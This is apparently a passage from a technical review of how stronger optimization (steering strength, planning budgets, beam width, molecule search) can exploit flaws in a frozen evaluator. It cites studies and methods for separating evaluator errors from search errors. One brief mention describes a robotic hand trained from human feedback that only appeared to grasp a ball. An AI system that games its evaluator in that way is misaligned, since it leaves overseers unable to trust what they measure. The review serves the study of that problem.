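In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest comparisons of steering methods, with 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions. Another language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

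With every steering method tested, answers followed the instructions less as the strength increased. In a later layer, the concept score rose fairly steadily with strength. In earlier layers it rose and then fell, so the strongest steering failed to produce even the intended concept. At the best strength for each concept, difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.24 overall, compared with 0.89 for asking for the concept in the prompt.

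Part of the weakness came from poorly chosen directions. In the same comparison, vectors from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break activations down into many separate features, averaged only 0.17. But when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features with a supervised method in *Steering LLMs?*, the vectors came close to the performance of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that averaged 0.62 in *AxBench*. Better selection could not have helped so much if large pushes simply damaged the model in any direction.

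Later sweeps show a similar trade-off. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tests 224 combinations of layer and steering strength for moving a model's prose between calm and stormy registers, with strengths from 5% to 50% of the activation's average length. Moderate to strong steering in the middle layers controlled the register best, but stronger steering made the text less coherent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also found, in tests on Qwen3.6-27B, that coherence declined at higher coefficients under uniform steering. It did not decline in the same way under two methods that shifted the activations in a more controlled way.

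As *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) explains, the steering coefficient $\alpha$ also affects both the direction and the length of an activation. A sweep that reports only $\alpha$ therefore mixes the two effects. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns the activation by 27 degrees and increases its length to 11.2. If the activation's original length is 5, the same vector turns it by 45 degrees and increases its length to 7.1. Across the seven models tested, the concepts depended mainly on the angle, while changes in length could harm fluency and capability even when the angle stayed fixed.

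### Random directions as a control

Adding a large enough vector in any direction to a network's activations will disrupt the network, because later layers receive activations unlike those they learned to process. A falling reference score could therefore mean that the steering direction represents a flawed objective, or only that the vector was too large. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can repeat the sweep with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer. They should also measure general quality, such as fluency, alongside the reference score.

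| Steering with the real direction | Steering with random directions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score rises, reference score falls | Both change little | The direction itself is wrong |
| Reference score falls | Reference score falls just as far | General damage |
| Reference score falls | Reference score falls, but less | Both, with the difference due to the direction |

*Angular Steering* (2025) describes a simple version of this control for a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Rotating within a randomly chosen plane had little or no steering effect on five of six models. This suggests that the behaviour depended on the direction, but the control doesn't measure whether the random rotations made the text worse.

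Vectors of equal length don't necessarily disturb a network equally. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use the approximation

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^{\top} F v,$$

where $\kappa$ is the KL divergence between the model's original and steered outputs on unrelated prompts, and the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the outputs are to a push in each direction. If the outputs are four times as sensitive to the real direction, by this measure, as to a random one, the random vector has to be twice as long to cause the same disturbance. With equal lengths, the random vector would look harmless only because the network largely ignores it. Luo and colleagues therefore adjust the length of each vector until $\kappa$ is about 0.1. The approximation holds only for small pushes, so at high strengths the divergence has to come from direct measurement.

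One experiment tested a steering vector intended to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. The vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23 on a logarithmic scale. None of 320 random directions produced as large a shift, but 5% of them exceeded 2.35, more than half the vector's effect. Of another 320 directions, drawn at random from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most, 5% exceeded 3.84, but again none matched the vector.

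The strictest control reused the pairs of examples behind the real vector but randomly swapped the two members of each pair before averaging. Four of these 320 vectors outperformed the real one, and the result failed the preregistered test. But all four had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the real vector. A control built from the same examples can therefore contain much of the direction it is supposed to remove, so Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the control and real vectors align.

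Their experiment used one level of disturbance and measured a change in behaviour, not a decline in quality. A test for amplification would need to use the same controls at every coefficient and measure the reference score.

### When steering optimizes an objective

Steering counts as optimization only if it moves the activation in a direction that increases a score. The clearest case uses a *linear probe*, a classifier that detects a concept in an activation $h$ by computing $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. The gradient of this score with respect to $h$ is $w$, so adding $\alpha w$ to the activation is gradient ascent on the probe's score. The probe is the frozen evaluator, and $\alpha$ sets the optimization pressure.

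*AxBench* measured how well each method detected concepts in ordinary text, then steered with the same directions. The detection score was the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

| Source of the direction | Detection | Overall steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |

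The three are almost equally good detectors, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. A direction's accuracy on ordinary activations therefore did not predict how well it would steer. Each score was taken at the method's best strength, so the scores don't measure how quickly each method deteriorates as strength increases. None of the twelve methods compared was a random direction, so general damage from steering could explain part of the probe's poor result.

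If researchers steer along $w$ and read the probe at the same layer, the proxy score automatically rises by $\alpha$ times the squared length of $w$. A proxy that scores the finished text would be more informative, because steering might not have had the intended effect there. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) discusses earlier findings that some vectors produce the opposite of the behaviour they are meant to encourage.

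Steering with a vector taken from contrasting examples, with no evaluator, changes behaviour without optimizing a specified objective. Defining the objective afterwards as movement along the vector would make every push count as successful optimization, even if the vector were random. Steering can also change the objective itself. If a vector alters which target an agent pursues, each coefficient gives the agent a different goal, so a sweep over coefficients does not hold the learned objective fixed.

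## Planning budgets and beam width

Unlike steering, varying an agent's planning budget leaves its objective unchanged. Many agents choose actions by searching through imagined futures and scoring them. Researchers can let a trained agent search longer without changing its weights or how it scores those futures.

A planner's score can be wrong either because the agent misjudges how good an outcome is, which is an error in its objective, or because it mispredicts the outcome of an action. If more search lowers the reference score, researchers have to find out which error caused the drop.

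### How a planner searches

MuZero, a system that the AI company DeepMind built to learn games and control tasks, plans with three learned parts.

- The *world model* predicts the state and reward that will follow an action.
- The *value function* estimates all the reward still to come from a state, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game.
- The *policy prior* gives each action a probability before any search takes place.

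The search consists of *simulations*. Each one starts from the current state and follows promising actions through the futures explored so far. When it reaches an untried action, it adds the predicted result to the tree and uses that state's value to update the average value of every action on the path. At each state $s$, the simulation takes the action $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

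Here $Q$ is the action's average value so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\pi$ is its prior probability. $N(s)$ counts the simulations that have left state $s$, and $N(s,a)$ counts those that took action $a$. The factor $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. After the last simulation, MuZero selects an action based on how often the simulations took each one.

Running more simulations increases the optimization pressure and also weakens the prior's influence on the search. With MuZero's constants, an untried action with a prior probability of 1% gets an exploration bonus of about 0.13 after 100 simulations, 0.32 after 625 and 0.78 after 3,125. A larger budget therefore pushes the search towards actions that the agent rarely took in training, where training has corrected its value estimates least.

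Other planners have different settings for pressure. A limit on depth controls how many steps ahead the search looks. Some planners sample whole sequences of actions, so the number of samples matters, and text generators keep a fixed number of partial sentences, called the *beam width*. (Extra thinking steps may play a similar role in recurrent agents, but those agents have no explicit score to read off.)

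### More simulations for trained MuZero agents

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MuZero agents and then changed only how much the agents searched. They tested seven tasks, with ten agents per task. In training, the agents used 10 simulations per move in Minipacman (a simplified Pac-Man), 25 in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 50 in the other tasks.

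At these normal budgets, the agents scored a median of 7.4 percentage points higher than they did without search. At 625 simulations, a much larger budget, they scored a median of 4.7 points lower than at their normal budgets.

Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the learned world model with the real simulator, which predicts every outcome correctly, but kept the agents' value function and policy prior. Budgets of 25, 125 and 625 simulations now raised the median score by about 2 points instead of lowering it. The 4.7-point loss therefore probably came mostly from the learned model's prediction errors, which can compound over long imagined sequences, rather than from errors in judging which outcomes were good.

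The effect varied widely between tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the reward, which is 1 if reward always rises with more simulations and −1 if it always falls.

| Task | Learned world model | Real simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah (running) | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 0.32 | 0.48 |
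| Hero (Atari game) | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari game) | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |

With the learned model, only the correlations for Acrobot, Sokoban and Minipacman were statistically significant. Ms. Pacman scores more than doubled with the simulator, but the comparison is unfair because the simulator also reveals when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent normally can't see.

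### When the value function is the weak part

A second set of tests provides better evidence about the learned objective. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on only 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned world model, reward rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply, whereas the decline with the simulator began at 3,125 simulations.

The simulator makes no mistakes, so the world model can't have caused the later decline. The remaining learned parts are the value function and the policy prior, which were applied to mazes unlike those they were trained on. This is the closest the study comes to an amplification signature, because the weights are frozen, the predictions are exact, and the reward eventually falls as the search gets stronger. However, it is a single game, and the correlation between search and reward with the simulator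 was still positive over the whole range of budgets (0.25 on mazes like those in training and 0.33 on a different kind).

The researchers also replaced the tree search with *breadth-first search*, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance fell sharply with any amount of this search, even with the simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so with five steps of search an agent can try each one and take the one that leads to the highest value. This agent did far worse than one that just followed the policy prior.

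Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to large value errors on actions that the prior considers unlikely. That is plausible, but their breadth-first search also ignores the prior, keeps the highest value found instead of the average, and chooses the final action by value instead of by visit count, all unlike MuZero's usual search. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

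Ordinary noise might also be enough. Suppose the best of five actions is worth 0.1 more than the others, and each value estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The action with the highest estimate is then the best one only about 33% of the time. If the prior already finds the best action 90% of the time, ignoring it cuts that to about 33%, even though the value function has no systematic bias.

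| Search | Learned parts in use | Result of more search |
|---|---|---|
| Usual search, learned world model | World model, value function, prior | 4.7 points below normal at 625 simulations |
| Usual search, simulator | Value function, prior | About 2 points above normal |
| Usual search, simulator, new mazes | Value function, prior | Decline from 3,125 simulations |
| Breadth-first search, simulator | Value function | Collapse at any budget |

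The study has no reference arm. Such an arm could keep the simulator and replace the value function with the reward the agent would actually collect by playing on from each state. If the decline at 3,125 simulations then disappeared, errors in the value function would be the likely cause.

Experiments that vary planning during training don't hold the value function fixed, because the search supplies the data that the agent learns from. Hamrick and colleagues also varied search depth during training, and found that deeper search helped in Go but hurt in Minipacman. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) found that intermediate budgets worked best for AlphaZero, a predecessor of MuZero that plans with exact rules. But they fixed the total computing time, so an agent that planned more had less experience. In a car-driving task, the agent finished 750 episodes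 with 16 simulations per step and only 93 with 128.

### Wider search with frozen world models

More recent planners often have no value function. A *latent world model* turns an image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and predicts how the embedding will change if a robot takes certain actions. The planner scores a sequence of actions by how close the predicted embedding is to that of a goal image. It usually searches for a good sequence with the *cross-entropy method*, which samples many sequences, keeps the best few, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats.

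Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested two frozen latent world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, with a small and a large planning search. The small search used 5 rounds of 64 samples and the large one used 30 rounds of 300, about 28 times as many in total. In Push-T, a simulated robot has to push a T-shaped block into position. When JEPA-WM carried out a single plan without revising it, its success rate on this task rose from 12.5% with the small search to 67.4% with the large one.

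The researchers also carried out every candidate from the last round of the search, which shows where the improvement came from. The table gives results for JEPA-WM as percentages of 144 episodes.

| Task | Search | Chosen plan succeeds | At least one candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 61.8 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
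| PointMaze | Large | 77.1 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T | Small | 12.5 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T | Large | 67.4 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall | Small | 27.1 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
| Wall | Large | 73.6 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

The chosen plan is an average of the best candidates, so its success rate can differ from that of the top-scored one. After the large search, the top-scored candidate did no better than a random one from the same round. Searching by score had led to a good region, but the score no longer predicted which candidates there would do better. This resembles benign Goodhart, where the proxy becomes less informative under pressure without causing harm.

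To separate prediction errors from scoring errors, Zhang and Li recomputed each candidate's score from the state it actually reached. They measured *normalized regret*, which is 0 if the score always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than chance. For JEPA-WM's candidates from the last round of the small search, using the actual states instead of the predicted ones cut regret from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T. Most of the regret on PointMaze therefore came from prediction errors. On Push-T, distance to the goal image was a poor guide to the best candidate even when computed from the actual states, but stronger search on it still raised success more than fivefold.

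The main limitation here is that two budgets are too few to show a turning point. Success may have peaked between 320 and 9,000 samples, or it may fall beyond 9,000.

### Thirty iterations towards the wrong target

In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied both the objective and the planning budget, using five budgets. They used a frozen world model, LeWM, to plan five actions at a time towards one of three targets: the final goal, a nearby waypoint predicted by a network, or a waypoint taken from a recording of a similar route. These are the success rates on Push-T, in percent, for 128 starting positions.

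| Iterations of search | Final goal | Predicted waypoint | Recorded waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 25.8 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 48.4 | 69.5 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 52.3 | 69.5 |

Thirty search iterations towards the final goal achieved almost nothing, although the same model and search worked well with either kind of waypoint. Distance to a far-off goal is a bad objective for a planner that looks only five actions ahead, because many routes lead away from the goal before approaching it.

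Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen even with perfect predictions and a perfect search. In their example, every state lies on the curve $(s, s^2)$, the goal is at $s = 2$, and a five-action plan can increase $s$ by at most 0.625. The squared distance to the goal is

$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2.$$

At $s = -1$ this distance is 18. The longest possible plan reaches $s = -0.375$, where the distance is about 20.5, and shorter steps forward also increase it. The best plan under this objective is to stay still, so the planner never moves.

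The objective in this experiment is clearly wrong, but more search does not amplify the error. Success towards the final goal is about as low after one iteration as after thirty. The experiment is still a useful warning, because someone who tested only the final goal might wrongly blame the world model.

The other tasks show little sign of a downturn. The largest fall was on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, where success with recorded waypoints dropped from 85.9% at 10 iterations to 75.8% at 30. This drop may well be chance. It is about two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent, the study includes many such comparisons, and success from slightly altered starting positions rose from 75.4% to 78.9% over the same range.

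*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) also found that the objective could cause failures. Replacing the usual distance with a learned cost based on time raised success to 98% for both near and far goals. But the learned cost did badly with a different world model, whose predicted states drifted from the encodings of real images. An objective can therefore be good on real states and still fail on the predicted states that a planner has to score.

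Chen (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test in *When More Planning Hurts*. He replayed the same first ten commands in each Push-T episode, then varied the number of plan updates for the next decision only, keeping the budget for later decisions the same. Of 16 episodes, 9 succeeded with 4 updates, 8 with 8, and 7 with 12. In both cases where success turned into failure, the plan with more updates had a better proxy score. The design is excellent, but both cases came from a single scene, tested with two related world models, so the result is anecdotal.

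### Beam search in machine translation

Translation offers a simpler test because it needs no world model: the planner knows exactly what sentence it will have after adding a word. A translation model gives a probability to every possible translation $y$ of a sentence $x$, one word at a time:

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_j \ln P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x).$$

*Beam search* looks for the most probable translation. It extends each partial translation by every possible next word and keeps the $k$ most probable results, where $k$ is the beam width. With $k = 1$, it takes the most probable word at each step. The proxy score is the model's log-probability. The reference score is usually BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human translation.

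A *search error* occurs when beam search misses the translation to which the model gives the highest probability. A *model error* occurs when the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, notes that beam search looks so crude that we might expect search errors to be the main problem. If they were, wider beams should improve translations.

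Wider beams often made translations worse. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles listed this problem among six challenges for machine translation in a 2017 survey, as *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) recounts. In the survey's English–German test, BLEU peaked at a beam width of 10, then fell as wider beams produced translations that were too short.

### Exact search and the empty translation

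In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) translated 2,169 English sentences into German using a search that always finds the translation with the highest probability under the model. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their program abandons any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. This rules out enough possibilities to make the exact search feasible.

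| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam width 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search had produced good translations only because it usually failed to find the most probable one. Even with a beam width of 100, this failure occurred for 53.6% of sentences.

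The model's most probable translation is more often empty for long sentences. In the experiment, it was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Suppose each word of a good translation has a probability of 0.7. A 10-word translation then has a probability of about 0.028, and a 20-word one about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is less probable than the first but more probable than the second. Random sampling would produce the empty translation only about once in a thousand attempts. A beam of width 10 drops it as soon as ten partial translations have higher probabilities, which is likely at the first word.

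Stahlberg and Byrne showed how much of the damage came from this preference for short outputs by dividing each translation's log-probability by its length and searching again. They used about half of the test sentences to keep the running time manageable, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

| Search | BLEU, original score | BLEU, score divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Beam width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
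| Beam width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Exact search lost 9.8 BLEU points compared with a beam of width 10 under the original score, but none under the repaired score. In another test, the researchers forced exact search to produce translations of the same length as those from beam search, and both methods again had the same BLEU, 37.0.

These results come close to a full amplification signature because the evaluator is frozen, the drop appears under stronger search, and correcting one error removes the drop. The experiment also applies the maximum possible optimization pressure, which best-of-n can't do. A reference arm would add little, because an exact search for the highest BLEU can't return a lower BLEU than beam search.

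Developers train a translation model to predict text, not to rate it, and the most probable output can be unrepresentative even if every probability is correct. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which almost never happens. Some of the harm may therefore come from using probability as a measure of quality. This doesn't explain the empty translations, because people almost never translate a sentence by writing nothing, so a perfect model would give that output a probability close to zero.

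### Other outputs that wide beams find

Besides empty translations, wider beams can produce more copies of the original sentence. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) traced part of the quality loss to training data in which the "translation" was such a copy. A model trained on this data gives a low probability to starting a copy but a high probability to continuing one. A narrow beam drops the first copied word, but a wide beam may keep it, and the rest of the copy then scores very well. On English–French, copies made up 2.6% of outputs at a beam width of 1 and 3.5% at 20. Removing copies from the training data and restricting the search greatly reduced the loss.

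Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found a similar pattern in three text-generation tasks. Wider beams returned more sequences in which a very improbable word near the start was followed by highly probable words. The Fields Institute's *Understanding Beam Search Degradation in Neural Sequence Decoding*, an abstract for a talk on this work, reports that such sequences tended to get lower quality scores, and that preventing beam search from taking very improbable steps eliminated the decline in quality.

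This explains how a wide beam can act like a much larger best-of-n sample. The search can reach an output that begins with an improbable step without drawing it by chance. This also suggests why limiting the search can work as well as repairing the evaluator. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) argues that the so-called curse of beam search is a blessing, because imperfect search produces good text from models whose most probable output is often an empty string.

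*Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) found that wider beams did not reduce accuracy in networks that produce the inflected forms of words, such as plurals and past tenses. Yet these networks were of the same general type as those used for translation.

### Wide beams in newer models

The effect persists in some newer models, but it is far from universal.

| Source | Model and task | Effect of a wider beam |
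|---|---|---|
| *Salute the Classic* (2024) | Fine-tuned language model, German to English | BLEU rises, and a measure of meaning barely changes |
| *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) | NLLB-200, English to 124 languages | About half the languages benefit from a width of 7 |
| *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) | Multilingual translation model | BLEU falls significantly as more outputs appear in the wrong language |
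| *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) | Command R, answering in a language other than that of the prompt | Correct-language rate falls from 73.9% at width 1 to 65.6% at width 10 for non-Indo-European languages |

Most of these tests stop at a beam width of about 10, where the older translation models performed best. They show that moderate search is often safe in newer models, but not that the most probable output is a good one. None of the four gives results for an exact search.

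*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) changed the evaluator while keeping the language model and search procedure the same. When beam search favoured text to which the model assigned high probability, a width of 4 left Qwen's score almost unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. When a *process reward model*, a network trained to judge each step of an answer, scored the candidates instead, Qwen improved by 3.4 points, Llama by 6.2 and Mistral by 8.9. This suggests that the evaluator caused the declines, though they are less certain than the gains because Llama's score at width 4 had a standard error of 3.4 points.

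### Applying the translation test to planners

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, applied the distinction between search errors and model errors to latent world models. For each task, they had a sequence of actions known to reach the goal. When a planner failed, they scored this sequence with the planner's own scoring function. They attributed the failure to the search if it scored higher than everything the search had tried, and to the scoring otherwise.

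They then made the search four times larger. They measured how much this improved each plan's predicted and actual distances to the goal, and calculated the correlation between the two improvements.

| | Push-T, DINO-WM | Push-T, JEPA-WM | Metaworld, DINO-WM | Metaworld, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures due to search | 29 of 34 | 23 of 28 | None | None |
| Successes, normal search | 62 of 96 | 68 of 96 | 45 of 112 | 27 of 112 |
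| Successes, larger search | 70 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 43 of 112 | 34 of 112 |
| Correlation of improvements | 0.51 | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the larger search found a better predicted score in 108 of 112 cases, but these improvements were almost unrelated to what happened when the robot acted. Success did not clearly fall. The signed gap therefore grew while the reference score stayed roughly level, which is a weaker result than an amplification signature.

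On Metaworld, the search was exploiting errors in DINO-WM's predictions of what would happen, not a problem with the goal. The distance score ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to the outcomes that the plans actually reached, but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when applied to the predicted outcomes.

Jia and colleagues also varied the size of the prediction error by storing the weights of the Push-T world models with less numerical precision. At full precision, scoring caused 22% of DINO-WM's failures on a set of development tasks. At 6 bits it caused 80%, and at 3 bits it caused all of them. They used the same search budget throughout, so the results don't show whether a larger search would do more damage to a less precise model. Repeating the larger search at each level of precision would test that.

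## Choosing the trusted reference

In the Push-T experiments, the simulator shows whether the block ended up in the right place. Most objectives have no such check, so researchers need a substitute reference. Every turning point and signed gap they report depends on it, and with a bad one they may see a decline that never happened or miss a real one.

### What the reference has to do

The reference has to stay valid on the unusual outputs that strong search produces. High accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of this.

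The trusted reference also must not share the frozen evaluator's errors. Suppose search makes answers more padded, which lowers their true quality by 1 point, and the evaluator overrates the padding by 1.5 points. With a perfect reference, researchers would see the reference score fall by 1 and the signed gap (evaluator score minus reference score) grow by 1.5. If the reference overrates the padding by 1.2 points, its score rises by 0.2 and the gap grows by only 0.3, so researchers would miss the harm.

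Finally, researchers have to avoid using the reference for selection. They can easily break this rule indirectly, for example by using reference scores to tune the search or to decide which training run to report.

### Types of reference

| Reference | Cost | Independence from the evaluator | Validity on unusual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ground truth | Very low | Complete | Complete, but few tasks have one |
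| Simulator | Low to moderate | High, unless it is a fitted model | Good within the conditions it covers |
| Larger gold model | Low | Partial | Uncertain |
| Held-out evaluator | Low | Weak | About as poor as the frozen evaluator's |
| Human judges | High | Good, unless the evaluator learned their mistakes | Good for flaws that people notice |

Some evaluators that look like simulators are learned models. Many molecule-design studies maximize logP, a measure of how a compound divides between oil and water, and treat the software that computes it as exact. Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, point out that this software uses a linear model fitted to measurements. Searches for high logP have often produced unrealistic molecules, and such a model may be badly wrong about them.

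Gold models are popular because they can score answers much faster than people can. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all with proxy and gold models in about 700 GPU-hours. At one minute per answer, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about a century to score them.

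Even if people judge only the selected answers, detecting small differences takes many judgements. If people prefer one policy's answers 52% of the time, an experiment needs about 4,900 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. Human judgements are also noisy. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%.

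Human judges can also make the same errors as the evaluator. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained from human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. An evaluator trained on such judgements learns the same mistake, and adding judges who watch from the same angle would not expose it.

### Putting both scores on one scale

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, using the formula

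$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{r}(y) - \hat{r}(y'))}}.$$

Only differences between scores matter here, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Recentering*, described earlier, removes this ambiguity by shifting the scores so that the base policy's average is zero.

The scale of the scores also needs adjusting. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on labels that showed which answer the gold model scored higher but not by how much. After the experiments, they multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that best reproduced the gold model's preference probabilities on validation pairs. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

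More than one way of rescaling is reasonable, and the choice determines whether best-of-1,000 has a gap for the noisy but harmless evaluator described earlier.

| Scaling of the proxy | Factor | Proxy score | True quality | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| Match the spread of true quality on base outputs | 0.894 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 0.34 |
| Match the average true quality at each proxy score | 0.8 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 0 |

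The last option removes the gap that independent noise produces, so any gap that remains has another cause. With any option, researchers should set the constants on base outputs and keep them fixed at every pressure. The turning point depends less on these choices, because multiplying scores by a positive constant doesn't move the peak.

### Three classifiers for one property

When no reference is available, researchers can train extra evaluators as controls. Chemists face this problem when they search for molecules that a classifier rates as highly likely to act on a certain protein, because laboratory tests of the results are slow and expensive.

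In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment to see whether such searches exploit flaws in the classifier. For each of three proteins, they split a set of tested molecules into halves with the same proportion of active molecules and trained three classifiers.

| Classifier | Training data | Difference from the optimized classifier |
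|---|---|---|
| Optimized | First half | None |
| Model control | First half | Random seed |
| Data control | Second half | Training molecules |

Each classifier was a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that each classify a molecule as active or inactive. The score is the share of trees that classify it as active, and the random seed affects how the trees grow. Only the optimized classifier guided the search.

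Suppose the final molecules score 0.9 on average with the optimized classifier, 0.7 with the model control and 0.4 with the data control. The optimized classifier and the model control learned from the same molecules, so the difference of 0.2 comes from quirks of the optimized random forest. The further drop of 0.3 comes from quirks of the first half of the data. Errors common to both halves, such as a fault in the original laboratory tests, affect all three scores, so comparing them doesn't reveal these errors.

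Renz and colleagues ran three search methods ten times on each protein. A detailed summary, *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, reports that the optimized score rose above both control scores for every method and protein. The data control score was the lower of the two and sometimes fell while the optimized score was still rising. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting biases, more of them in the data than in the individual model.

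They recommend stopping a search when the control scores level off. This is sensible in drug design, but a study of optimization pressure that did the same would need another trusted reference.

In a related test on language models, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds, then used best-of-n to choose the answer whose lowest score among the five was highest. The gold score did not decline, even at 12,500 samples. Much of the decline with a single reward model therefore probably came from errors specific to its seed, since taking the lowest score would not have helped if all five models had overrated the same answers.

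### Disagreement before any search

Renz and colleagues' conclusion assumes that their classifiers agreed about high-scoring molecules to begin with. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) tested this assumption in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training, added close chemical variants to enlarge the sample, and compared the classifiers' scores.

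Among the molecules that the optimized classifier rated highest, its scores already differed from the data control's by about 0.3 on average. For one protein, EGFR, even molecules that the optimized classifier scored at 0.5 to 0.6 had data-control scores below 0.2.

Langevin and colleagues then calculated what the control scores should look like if the search had not made this disagreement any worse. If $P_t(s)$ is the distribution of optimized scores at step $t$ of the search, and $P_0(c \mid s)$ is the distribution of control scores among held-out molecules with optimized score $s$, the expected distribution of control scores is

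$$P_t^{\text{expected}}(c) = \sum_s P_t(s)\,P_0(c \mid s).$$

The actual control scores never fell below the 95% range from this calculation. The initial disagreement could therefore explain the whole divergence.

The small datasets are a likely cause. The EGFR set had 842 molecules but only 40 active ones, so each half contained about 20. A molecule that resembles one of the 20 in the first half may be active and still get a low data-control score because the second half contains nothing like it. A low score from a control trained on equally little data therefore doesn't show that the optimized classifier is wrong.

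Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start. In one, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half. In the other, they used forests with more trees and less freedom to fit individual molecules. The optimized and control scores then stayed close together during the search. But the team also started the searches from held-out molecules instead of a random sample of a large database, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

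This reply defends the search methods but not the classifiers, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge. It is also a weaker objection to the amplification hypothesis than it may seem, because the calculation shows whether search has changed the relationship between the two scores, not whether search does harm. For a given prompt, best-of-n selects only by proxy score, so its outputs at each score have the same mix of quality as base outputs with that score. Best-of-n would therefore always pass this test, even with the defective evaluator described earlier, whose choice from 1,000 draws is worse on average than a random draw. The hypothesis predicts that search will amplify rare errors like this one, which already exist at zero pressure.

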